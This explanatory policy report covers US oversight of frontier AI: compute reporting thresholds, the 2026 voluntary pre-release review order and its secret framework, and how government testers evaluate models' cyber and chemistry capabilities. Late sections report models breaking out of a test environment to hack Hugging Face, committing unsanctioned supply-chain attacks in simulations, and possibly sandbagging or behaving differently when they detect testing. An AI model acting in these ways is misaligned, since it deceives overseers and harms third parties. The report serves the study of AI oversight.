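BIS noted in September 2024 that the general threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". The first model above it in the data behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, a month after Biden's order lapsed. On these estimates, no publicly released model crossed the general threshold while the order was in force, so company reports about models of that size probably concerned plans and unfinished work.

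The number has grown since. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* cites estimates from April 2025 of two public models above 10^26 operations and about 30 above 10^25, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected about 10 models above 10^26 by 2026 and around 30 by the start of 2027, with plausible extremes of 10 and 80. Its central projection is more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts a median of 81 by the end of 2028, with a 90 per cent interval of 45 to 148.

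Actual counts are uncertain because many developers no longer publish the details. When Epoch AI infers a model's training compute from its test scores, it is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic probably used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations to train Claude Opus 4, a range that includes the threshold. Anthropic knows the true figure, and the government could have demanded it under the 2023 order.

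In September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still that of Grok 4, a model from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Yet Epoch estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Either that growth has slowed sharply or developers have stopped disclosing enough for an estimate. The second seems more likely, because companies have kept building bigger data centres.

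Epoch AI measures data centres in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip that can perform about 10^15 operations a second in a number format commonly used for training. About 100,000 of these chips would reach the cluster threshold. In early September 2024, days before BIS published its rule, the largest AI data centre in Epoch AI's records had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. By late May 2026 the largest had about 760,000, and roughly 20 American sites had passed 100,000. The chips at a site do not always form a single cluster, but the threshold would now cover many ordinary data centres as well as the largest.

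Biden's order allowed the Commerce Department to raise the thresholds. This would have kept down the number of reports as more models, including some far behind the frontier, passed the original thresholds. But officials would then have stopped receiving reports on models they once considered worth watching, and a model that was dangerous at 10^26 operations in 2025 does not become safer because later models use more.

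### What compute reveals and what it misses

The main advantage of a compute threshold is timing, since developers have to plan for chips, electricity and money months before there is a model to test. Officials who hear of a planned training run can ask about security before the model's weights exist and could be stolen. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), a legal paper, calls thresholds "simple and clean, albeit imprecise". Thresholds rely on scaling laws, the observed tendency of models to improve fairly predictably with more computing.

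But developers can improve a model without using more training compute. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists better data, optimisation techniques and new architectures among the ways to do so. As these methods spread, a model well below the threshold can match an older one above it.

Distillation is another way to get a capable model with little computing. A developer has a large model write millions of answers and trains a smaller model to imitate them. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 4.2 × 10^24 operations, about 4 per cent of the reporting threshold, excluding the computing that went into the large model. The government might have had a full report on the large model and none on the many smaller ones trained on its answers. This matters less if the smaller models are much weaker, but one that keeps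 a single dangerous skill could still cause harm.

BIS defined training to include further training of an existing model. However, its rule covered "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations, whereas Biden's order covered any model whose training had used more than that in total. If a developer used 8 × 10^25 operations in a first phase and 4 × 10^25 in a second, the total of 1.2 × 10^26 would exceed the order's threshold. Under the BIS wording, the developer could argue that these were two separate runs and that neither was reportable. BIS could have fixed this in a final rule by counting all of a model's training together.

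A training threshold also excludes the computing used to run a model after training. Many current models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model that uses a trillion parameters per token performs 2 × 10^15 operations to write 1,000 tokens and 2 × 10^18 to write a million. The model may solve problems with a million tokens that it could not solve with 1,000, but its training total stays the same.

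Users can also run many copies of a model at once as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

Compute can still be a useful trigger. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* treats it as an initial measure for choosing which models to examine more closely. Order 14110 used it that way, but relied on tests the companies had run for the examination itself. Trump's 2026 order instead designates models by their tested cyber capabilities. This can catch a dangerous model however little compute went into it, but only if officials can get access to the model.

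## Voluntary access before release under the 2026 order

### From Mythos to the signed order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so skilled at hacking that the company did not put it on general sale. Instead, it gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their own software. A later Epoch AI review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but found it unclear how much Mythos helped in practice with finding them. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Mythos triggered Trump's June order.

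Anthropic had decided on its own which organisations would get access to its model before attackers could. Order 14409 lets officials examine a model first and help make such decisions, if the developer agrees.

On 21 May Trump declined to sign a draft of the order, which he considered too regulatory. The draft gave officials up to 90 days with a model. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, reports that the version he signed on 2 June cut this to 30 days. The revision also gave the Commerce Secretary a larger role. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that much of the rest survived, including the NSA's part, which the trade publication Nextgov/FCW had revealed in May. Officials seem to have returned to the text quickly, since a government list of withheld documents includes a seven-page draft dated 24 May, according to Bot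 Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

The shorter period matters to developers. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which began a lawsuit over the scheme's secrecy, says they release new frontier models every few weeks or months. A model that waited 90 days could be out of date by its launch. But 30 days gives officials less time to find problems, and the Congressional Research Service says the review may be too short to identify risks.

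### What section 3 sets up

Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register, gives the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers. They must consult the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy from the White House. They must also consult the Commerce Secretary, through the director of NIST, so even the Secretary's enlarged role is only advisory.

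A developer that chose to take part would go through roughly these steps:

1. While the model is still under development, the developer asks the government whether it counts as a covered frontier model.
2. Officials compare the model's cyber capabilities with a threshold, and the NSA director decides after consulting other officials.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to trusted partners. Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property protect the model during this period.
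4. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together.
5. The partners get the model, and the developer releases it more widely when it is ready.

The last step is an inference, because section 3 contains nothing about general release. Officials need to test a model to learn whether it exceeds the threshold, but the order provides for access only to models that already count as covered. So a developer would presumably have to hand over its own test results or let officials try the model before the 30 days begin.

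The order's wording on the NSA director's role is also imprecise. It tells the agencies to "determine the threshold" for designation and then assigns "such a determination" to the director. Literally, this means the director sets the threshold, but the order doesn't say who applies it to a given model. Washington Technology and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) both interpret the order as having the director decide on individual models too. That reading is more workable because someone has to apply the threshold.

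The section closes with the no-licence clause discussed earlier.

### When the 30 days end

The order counts the 30 days back from the day developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The Congressional Research Service and the Federation of American Scientists both read it this way. Press accounts often count back from the model's public release instead. For example, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) described developers as having "up to 30 days" to submit models before they go public.

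OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June 2026 and to the public on 9 July. The framework did not exist yet, but suppose it had and OpenAI had offered the full 30 days. If that period ended at the partner release, officials would have received the model on 27 May, 43 days before the public did. If it ended at the public release, they would have received the model on 9 June and would still have been testing it when the partners began to use it.

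Protect Democracy's complaint describes the 30 days as exclusive access, before a developer can give the model to "any other entity", but the order does not mention exclusivity. The order would not stop a developer from letting an outside testing company use the model in the same weeks, although the unpublished framework might. The word "other" before "trusted partners" suggests that the drafters thought of the government as one of the partners.

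The developer has a lot of control over the timing. It picks the release date from which the period counts back, and the phrase "up to" lets it offer a week instead of a month. If a developer released a model to the public without a partner stage, officials would have no date to count from.

### What the order leaves out

Trump's 2026 order uses a classified measure of cyber capabilities to define a covered frontier model, so a developer has to ask the government whether its model qualifies. Under Biden's order, developers could calculate for themselves whether they had to report. The 2026 test is also narrower than Biden's definition, so a model that was good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would fall outside it.

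Participation is voluntary, so the order contains no penalty, even for a developer that gives officials access to a model for three days and then withdraws it. The Congressional Research Service notes that coverage will have gaps if major developers stay out or if the criteria are too narrow.

The order provides no new money, so the agencies must work within existing appropriations. The only cost it assigns is that of its own publication, which the Department of War must pay. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear which organisations would do the technical benchmarking and with what resources.

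The order's most important omission is that it does not require anyone to act on bad test results. Suppose officials testing a model before release discover that it can break into a water company's control systems. The order does not require them to write a report, or the developer to fix the problem or delay the release. Officials can tell the developer what they found and ask it to wait, but if it refuses, they need authority under another law to compel it.

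Under Section 5, the order gives no one, including developers, a right they can enforce in court. If an official leaked a model's weights, the developer could not sue under the order, though it might have a claim under a contract or another law. The Congressional Research Service points out that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems makes those systems a target. A developer that volunteers access therefore takes a real risk and relies on protections that the order leaves to the framework.

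The order cannot extend legal protection to companies that share information, which has caused trouble for its other main project, the clearinghouse for software flaws. The White House launched the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name GOLD EAGLE. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, companies that contribute to it depend on a 2015 law that shields them from liability when they share cyber threat data. That law lapsed for about six weeks in late 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods. A senior official conceded at the launch that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged".

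Some of the reviewing agencies are also potential customers. Three days after signing the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The NSA would examine models for danger while its parent department sought to use them. This could make the review better, since people who want to use a model for cyber operations have good reason to test it thoroughly. But a developer could also reasonably wonder whether officials would use its model for something other than testing, and the order leaves limits on "use" to the framework.

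### The framework of August 2026

The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but did not publish it. An official would confirm only that it was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, White House staff went through it with invited companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from people briefed on the meetings, who spoke to Axios for *Scoop* (2026).

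| | Order 14409 | The framework, as Axios reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold for cyber capabilities | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks |
| Open-weight models | No mention | Excluded |
| Stage at which developers approach officials | "Under development" | As close to public release as possible |
| Security during the review | Left to the framework | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |
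| Who carries out the review | Not specified, apart from the NSA director's determination | Various officials, not a single agency |

Unlike the order's definition, the reported one leaves out open-weight models and refers to national security risks in general, which could include biological weapons as well as hacking. How much wider it is in practice depends on what "state-of-the-art" and "national security risk" mean, and Axios' sources said the framework does not clearly define either. Companies with less advanced systems expect to fall outside it.

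Officials prefer to test nearly finished models. Developers often add safeguards late, so tests of an early version may reveal little about what customers will get. But if officials find a serious flaw three weeks before a launch, the developer has little time to retrain the model and strong commercial reasons not to.

The limit on employees' access could apply to the developer's staff or to the government's. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took it to mean that a developer's own staff could not freely use the model during the review. If so, the framework would restrict internal deployment, which neither order on frontier models does. But Axios' wording would also fit government employees, and the order calls for precautions against insider risk when the government has access. The second reading seems at least as likely, since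 stopping a company's engineers from using their best model for a month would be a major demand.

Reporters disagree about how much the companies knew before the meeting. Axios wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had given feedback on a draft, while Semafor reported on the morning of the meeting that these companies and Meta had not yet seen the details. Both accounts could be right if the final text differed much from the draft. Nolan reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, though one of her sources said only a handful were in the room for the discussion of the framework.

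The text is also short. Bot Mutiny reports that the government's list of withheld records includes a seven-page document of 31 July titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". That leaves little room for rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, permitted use and the choice of partners. The details may be in separate agreements with each company, or officials may not have settled them. According to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026), an article in the conservative Daily Signal, some people in the industry left the meeting feeling they had received little guidance. Others told Mitchell that this was natural for a framework that would change with the technology.

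The framework may have changed little in practice. The government had already examined GPT-5.6 before its public release, and Google said in July that it had given officials early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber. Semafor expected the framework to mirror these reviews. The framework may matter more for companies that had not worked with the government in this way, but they are the least likely to have seen it. Semafor later reported that people in the industry worried that companies outside the briefing might not volunteer, because they did not know what they would be volunteering for.

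### Open-weight models

The reported exclusion of open-weight models is odd for safety reasons, because a developer cannot recall published weights and officials would have to catch any problem before release. According to Axios, under a clause in the framework, nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release. That clause would still allow a review before release, but the framework does not provide for one.

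The best defence of excluding open-weight models does not explain why an American company about to publish a powerful one should be unable to ask for a review. The defence is that a voluntary American scheme could not reach the open-weight models that most worry Washington. Many of the strongest come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, said that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them. This is a good reason to expect little from the framework on China, and officials have considered other measures against Chinese models, including trade restrictions and an official warning against using them.

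Opinions differ on who gains from the exclusion of open-weight models. Their developers avoid a delay of up to a month, which could help them catch up with the leaders. But Nolan found that some people in the industry feared customers would prefer closed models because they would look "government-approved". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thought the exclusion could help Chinese open-source companies.

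It may not last. At the August meeting, officials told companies that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to Mitchell.

### Who becomes a trusted partner

A bank that gets a model with strong hacking skills a month before everyone else can find and fix flaws in its own software before criminals have the same tool. A software company can do the same, and can also start building products on the model before its competitors. The choice of early-access partners therefore affects both security and competition.

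The order's stated purposes for early access are to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. It does not list criteria for choosing partners, limit their number or explain what happens if the developer and the government disagree about one. Another section directs CISA to help agencies, state and local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure get access to cyber tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Its examples are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. These organisations may have one or two IT staff, so they might gain more from a security company with early access than from using the model themselves.

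The selection worked differently in two cases from June 2026. When the government began to relax its export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5, agencies designated the organisations that could use the model again, according to Protect Democracy's complaint. After officials asked OpenAI to begin with a limited preview of GPT-5.6, the company launched it with a group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The order's language about collaborating on the selection would fit the OpenAI case better, but it is loose enough to let officials do most of the choosing. The government did not publish its criteria in either case.

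Foreign governments do not know whether they can qualify. Axios asked the European Union, which declined to comment, and the United Kingdom, which did not respond (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unresolved whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

The Center for American Progress worries about favouritism and gives two hypothetical examples. In one, the administration makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but leaves out the Democratic National Committee. In the other, a president holds back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family has invested. The think tank argues that outsiders could not tell if either happened, which is true as long as both the criteria and the names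 are secret.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria based on what an organisation does. These might, for instance, admit any company that runs a large part of the electricity grid or maintains software that thousands of others rely on. A company that officials turned down could then at least argue that it met the criteria.

Publishing only the criteria would not show whether officials were following them, but publishing the partners' names could make those organisations targets for thieves, because they have early access to a powerful hacking tool. One compromise would be to publish the criteria and the number of partners in each industry, and to give the names in confidence to the relevant committees of Congress.

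### The dispute over secrecy

The order requires a classified benchmarking process but does not require the agencies to classify or publish the framework. On 3 August a White House official told Axios that unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". On 7 August Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act, and on 1 September it sued. In mid-September it narrowed its request to the framework, the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, the documents identifying trusted partners and the legal authority for both programmes.

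On 30 October the government refused to release anything. It had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and told Protect Democracy that it could not reasonably separate out any part for release. According to Bot Mutiny, the government withheld the framework under three of the Act's exemptions. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, and Exemption 5 mainly covers legal advice and agencies' internal deliberations.

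Exemption 1 is hard to reconcile with what the official said in August, though officials may have classified some or all of the text afterwards, or the official may have spoken carelessly. Exemption 5 is also hard to apply to a finished policy. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed his own request and described final agency decisions of this kind as "textbook public records". The government could answer that the framework is still evolving, but that would mean it was less complete on 1 August than the White House claimed. The case for Exemption 5 is weaker still if officials gave the text to companies, because the exemption protects communications within and between agencies. A judge can read the documents in private and order their release if the exemptions do not apply.

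Secrecy is easiest to defend for the benchmark. If the tasks were public, they would soon end up in training data, and a model might do well by remembering the answers. Developers would also have an incentive to train models to do badly on them, because a low score means no review. A developer who knew the threshold could aim to score just below it. Some tasks may also involve real, unfixed flaws, and publishing those tasks would help attackers.

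These arguments apply much less well to the framework. Nobody would get better at hacking or at cheating on the test by learning how to request a review, how long it takes, what officials may do with a model or how they choose partners. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Protect Democracy makes the same distinction in its complaint and is not asking for the benchmarks or the thresholds. The administration's defenders have cited national security and the fact that the document is changing. Security might justify withholding how a developer's weights are stored, but the government could black out those passages and publish the rest.

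The critics come from both parties. Some want less regulation and others want more, but they can agree on publishing the framework because neither group can tell what the current rules are. Stan (2026) describes this coalition in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* and argues that secrecy favours the large companies that have read the text. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach. The Cato Institute (2026) objects to a "hidden, black-boxed evaluation framework". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger federal rules, compares the framework to a rulebook for protecting the public that only the technology companies may read. Representative Lori Trahan would move the work to a civilian agency, where Congress could question it more easily.

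Secrecy also makes other testers' work harder. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By the end of August, both OpenAI and METR, an independent testing group, had published detailed accounts of what went wrong. Protect Democracy points out in its complaint that these testers cannot learn whether the government's review looks for the same kind of failure, so they may duplicate its work or leave gaps. Officials also told CAISI, the government's civilian testing unit, to pause its public reports on models while agencies implement the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

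Keeping the benchmark secret would matter less if outsiders could check it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. This slightly overstates the NSA's control, because the Treasury and CISA share in developing the benchmark and the director has to consult several officials. But the director does not have to follow their advice, and mistakes would be hard to notice. A threshold set too high would let a dangerous model reach the public without review, while one set too low would have officials spend their limited time on models that did not need review.

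The federation proposes to remedy this by bringing in federally funded research and development centres, non-profit institutions that do technical work for the government under long-term contracts. It names centres at MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University. The centres already have secure facilities and experience with AI and cybersecurity, and their contracts limit work for outside clients, so they do not depend on developers for money. They would assess the models and the standards, but government officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. The federation compares this with FedRAMP, the programme for approving cloud services for federal use, in which outside assessors examine a service before officials authorise it.

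Review by the centres would deal with technical mistakes better than with political ones. The centres are independent of the developers but not of the government, and the NSA's parent department would choose the assessors. A centre that depends on that department for funding might well report a badly designed test, but it would be in a weaker position to object to an unfair choice of partners. The extra step would also take time. The federation considers it manageable because the contracts and laboratories already exist, but with only 30 days for each model, the centres could probably do more good by checking the benchmark in advance than by repeating every test.

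## What government testers do with a model

CAISI signed its first testing agreements with developers nearly two years before Trump signed Order 14409. The test results published by CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), are the best public guide to what officials might learn from a model in 30 days. In autumn 2026 CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, but nearly all the documents about its testing use the older name.

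### CAISI's agreements with developers

The first agreements, in August 2024, were with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced three more on 5 May 2026, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then, according to the trade publication MeriTalk, CAISI had renegotiated the first two to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

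NIST took the announcement down within weeks without explanation, the trade publication CIO Dive reported. The text survives in a NIST e-mail bulletin. Removing the announcement did not by itself cancel any agreement. After Trump signed his order, the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* still listed all five companies among those that had submitted models to CAISI.

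Under the agreements, CAISI can evaluate models before release, keep testing them afterwards and do research with the developers. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts that CAISI convenes, gives regular feedback. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments.

Much remains up to the company. NIST says developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, so evidently they don't always. It expects the work to lead to "voluntary product improvements" and mentions no duty to submit every new model, wait for the results or fix what the testers find. A developer that has not signed an agreement has no obligations to CAISI. Meta, which attended the August briefing on the White House framework, is not one of the five companies.

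### Levels of access

A tester with ordinary access types questions into the same product that customers use. This shows whether the safeguards work but often hides what the model can do. If the model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the tester cannot tell whether it could have given a correct explanation.

To find out, the tester needs a version with weaker safeguards. Filters are separate programs that check what goes into the model and what comes out, so the developer can switch them off. A trained tendency to refuse is part of the weights, so removing it takes more training or a separate version of the model. CAISI and AISI tested American models for a joint report in July 2026 with "system-level safeguards disabled to reduce refusals", according to CAISI. This wording suggests the filters were off but the models may still have refused some requests.

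Testing a model without its safeguards shows what someone could do after defeating them. An ordinary customer could do less, so officials who want to know how dangerous a release would be need to test the model both with and without its safeguards.

Developers usually show customers only a summary of a model's written reasoning, or none of it. The full text can help a tester work out whether a model failed because it lacked the skill, a tool crashed or it decided not to try. The text is an incomplete record, since a model can reach an answer for reasons it never writes down. Developers use the full text themselves; OpenAI, for example, describes "universal monitoring" of full runs, including the reasoning, among its precautions for GPT-6 Astra. NIST's announcement does not mention reasoning text, so it is unclear whether CAISI's testers routinely get it.

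A developer's internal documents help testers decide where to look. Records of the training data could show whether it included the test questions. The developer's own test results could show which dangerous skills had improved most, and its release plans would show how the tested version differed from the one customers would get. But testers depend on the developer to hand over the right documents, and they may not know which ones exist.

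Officials who had the weights could run the model on their own computers, where the developer would not see their questions. This matters when the questions are secret, as some about nuclear weapons would be. Officials could also train the model further to remove its refusals, or study its internal calculations. But they would have to guard the weights and find enough hardware to run the model.

Having a model's weights does not guarantee a full test. Anyone can download Kimi K3, a Chinese model, but CAISI and AISI ran only some of their cyber tests on it because of how it was hosted. NIST does not explain whether American companies hand over their models' weights for classified testing or only provide a secure connection to their servers.

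### From a threat to a score

Testers start an evaluation by choosing a threat to test for. In February 2025 CAISI formed a research partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. Scale asked which area of national security to begin with, and the government chose chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

The next step is to build tasks that stand in for the threat. For the chemistry benchmark, DualChem, experts compiled 600 questions, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them. The questions cover techniques with both harmless and harmful uses, such as a synthesis method that could produce a useful material or a dangerous one. Scale kept the questions out of the models' training data.

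Scale then ran about 30 frontier models on the benchmark. They generally got half the questions right, and the best got about 67 per cent. Models often recognised that a question could have a harmful use and answered it anyway. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but did not find that pattern.

The accuracy figures alone are hard for officials to use. Scale wanted to know how much a model helps a novice, which testers call uplift. A score of 67 per cent does not show uplift unless it is compared with how a novice would do with textbooks and a search engine. Answering questions is also very different from making something in a laboratory.

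Cyber testers have an easier job because a computer can check whether a break-in worked. They use short puzzles, such as finding a piece of text hidden in a badly protected program, and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. In April 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview and found continued improvement on the puzzles but significant improvement on the longer simulated attacks, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Officials who relied on the puzzles alone might have underestimated the model's improvement.

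A score also needs a baseline, usually an older model or the time a human expert would take. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing company Irregular, uses OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On Irregular's short challenges, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent in simulated network attacks, against 94 for the older model, and 100 per cent in finding and exploiting flaws, against 85. The two models were almost level in evading detection, at 52 and 51. Because GPT-6 Astra got perfect scores in the first two categories, those challenges cannot show whether the next model is better.

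Finally, the testers report their findings to the developer and to other officials. A useful report gives the score and describes the tools, the time allowed and the number of attempts, because these conditions affect the score.

### Zero Energy

AISI has had to replace its ranges quickly. In April 2026 Mythos became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two models had solved a much harder range by 1 December.

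Zero Energy is the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its design, according to Zorz (2026), *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. Unlike the designers of The Last Ones, Zero Energy's designers deliberately planted no route for the attacker to find, so a model had to discover unintended weaknesses.

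Each model started on a computer that was connected to the network but had no account on it. The model's goal was to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows systems. It got no further instructions and no human help, and AISI had disabled its cyber safeguards.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
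| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Never solved | – | – |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the count of 12 runs, and the five hours is presumably the time of the fastest run. The model succeeded in all 12 runs, which is strong evidence that it can beat this network reliably. If its true success rate were below about 78 per cent, the chance of 12 successes in a row would be less than one in 20.

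The models also did original security research. They formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour in its earlier ranges.

It is less clear how the models would do against real companies. A mistake in the router's settings let them reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines. No human or AI defenders responded to the attack, and AISI had turned off one Windows protection because it worked badly in the simulation. But the network also had no real users to make mistakes and none of the neglected old software that attackers often exploit. Many real networks are probably easier to enter than Zero Energy, but an attacker would be more likely to get caught in a well-guarded one.

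Irregular's assessment of one of the same models, GPT-6 Astra, was more reassuring. It found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Irregular's and AISI's findings could both be right, because Zero Energy lacked some protections and gave the models an accidental head start. The testers' tools and budgets may also have differed. Still, an official who had read only Irregular's assessment would have been less worried about the model than one who had read only AISI's.

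The public response focused on the possible victims. The NCSC urged organisations to reassess their resilience.

### When a low score misleads

Testers try to get a model to perform at its best, which they call elicitation. They write clear instructions, choose tools, set limits on time and money, and build scaffolding, the software that lets a model run commands, keep notes and try again after a mistake. A success proves that the model can do a task, but a model that fails might still succeed on another attempt or under different conditions.

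A time limit can greatly affect a test's results. In the Zero Energy figures, GPT-6 Astra's median solution took 42.6 hours, so a tester who stopped every run after a day would have recorded at least half of those successes as failures. Zorz notes that AISI expects better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results.

Testers can also miss an ability by chance. AISI reports that a later version of Mythos completed another of its ranges, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. At that success rate, a tester who made only three attempts would see them all fail about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34). No model had completed the range before, so testing only an earlier version could also have led officials to conclude that Mythos couldn't complete it.

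A model may also recognise that it is being tested, for example because the network is tidy and has no real users. Developers train models partly on how they behave in test-like situations, so a model that can tell the difference may learn to be more careful in tests than elsewhere. It could also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, if it expected a high score to bring restrictions. Conversely, a model that thinks nothing in the test is real may do things it would not do to a real company.

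A model's knowledge that it is being tested is most serious a problem when testers want to know what it will choose to do. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others rely on, more often in simulations than previous OpenAI models did. If the model knew it was in a simulation, it might behave differently in real use. Tests of ability are less vulnerable because a model can fail on purpose but can't break into a network without the ability to do so.

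Testers can look in a model's reasoning text for signs of suspicion that it is being tested, or compare its behaviour in tests with records of real use, but they need the developer to provide both the text and the records. They can also make the tests more realistic, but a model with realistic tools and connections may be able to do real damage. AISI has published an incident report about unsanctioned behaviour by an agent during a routine cyber evaluation, and on 1 October it described recent changes to the security of its tests.

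### CAISI's published evaluations

Two of CAISI's published evaluations are about models from China's Moonshot AI. The first covers Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025. CAISI tested the model on cyber operations, software engineering, science and mathematics. It found that the model was the most capable from any Chinese developer when it was released, but still behind the leading American models. Kimi K2 Thinking was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, a Chinese model CAISI had tested earlier, particularly in cyber operations and mathematics.

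The second, a joint report with AISI, appeared on 23 July 2026 and covers Kimi K3, which completed The Last Ones. AISI judged the model able to attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access, as The Decoder reported. But like AISI's other early ranges, The Last Ones has a planted route, has no active defenders and does not penalise a model for setting off alarms.

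The testers also used ExploitBench, which gives a model a known flaw and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, according to TechInformed, a technology news site. The benchmark gives partial credit, so a model can earn points without completing an attack. Kimi K3 completed no attacks in 41 tasks based on flaws in part of the Chrome browser, while the best comparison models completed 20 on average.

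CAISI called these results preliminary. Weak elicitation might explain part of the gap, especially since the hosting arrangements limited the testing, but a gap of 20 tasks to none is probably too large for weak elicitation to explain fully.

Such comparisons help officials estimate how long they have before a skill they find in a closed model appears in one that anyone can download. In AISI's internal tests in 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier. AISI later found a smaller gap, but cautioned that this did not show how soon open-weight models would match the more recent jump in ability with Mythos. If the delay is only a few months, testing a closed model also gives early warning about models that CAISI's agreements do not cover.

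The report on Kimi K3 seems to be CAISI's last public evaluation before officials paused its reports. Scale, a CAISI partner, published DualChem in October despite the pause, so some of their joint work still reaches the public. The public generally does not see results on unreleased American models.

### CAISI's capacity and the 30 days

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models. That is about two a month if the count began with the August 2024 agreements.

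CAISI has done this work on $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That story calls CAISI "tiny", but no official count of its staff seems to be public. The department hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and that the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director.

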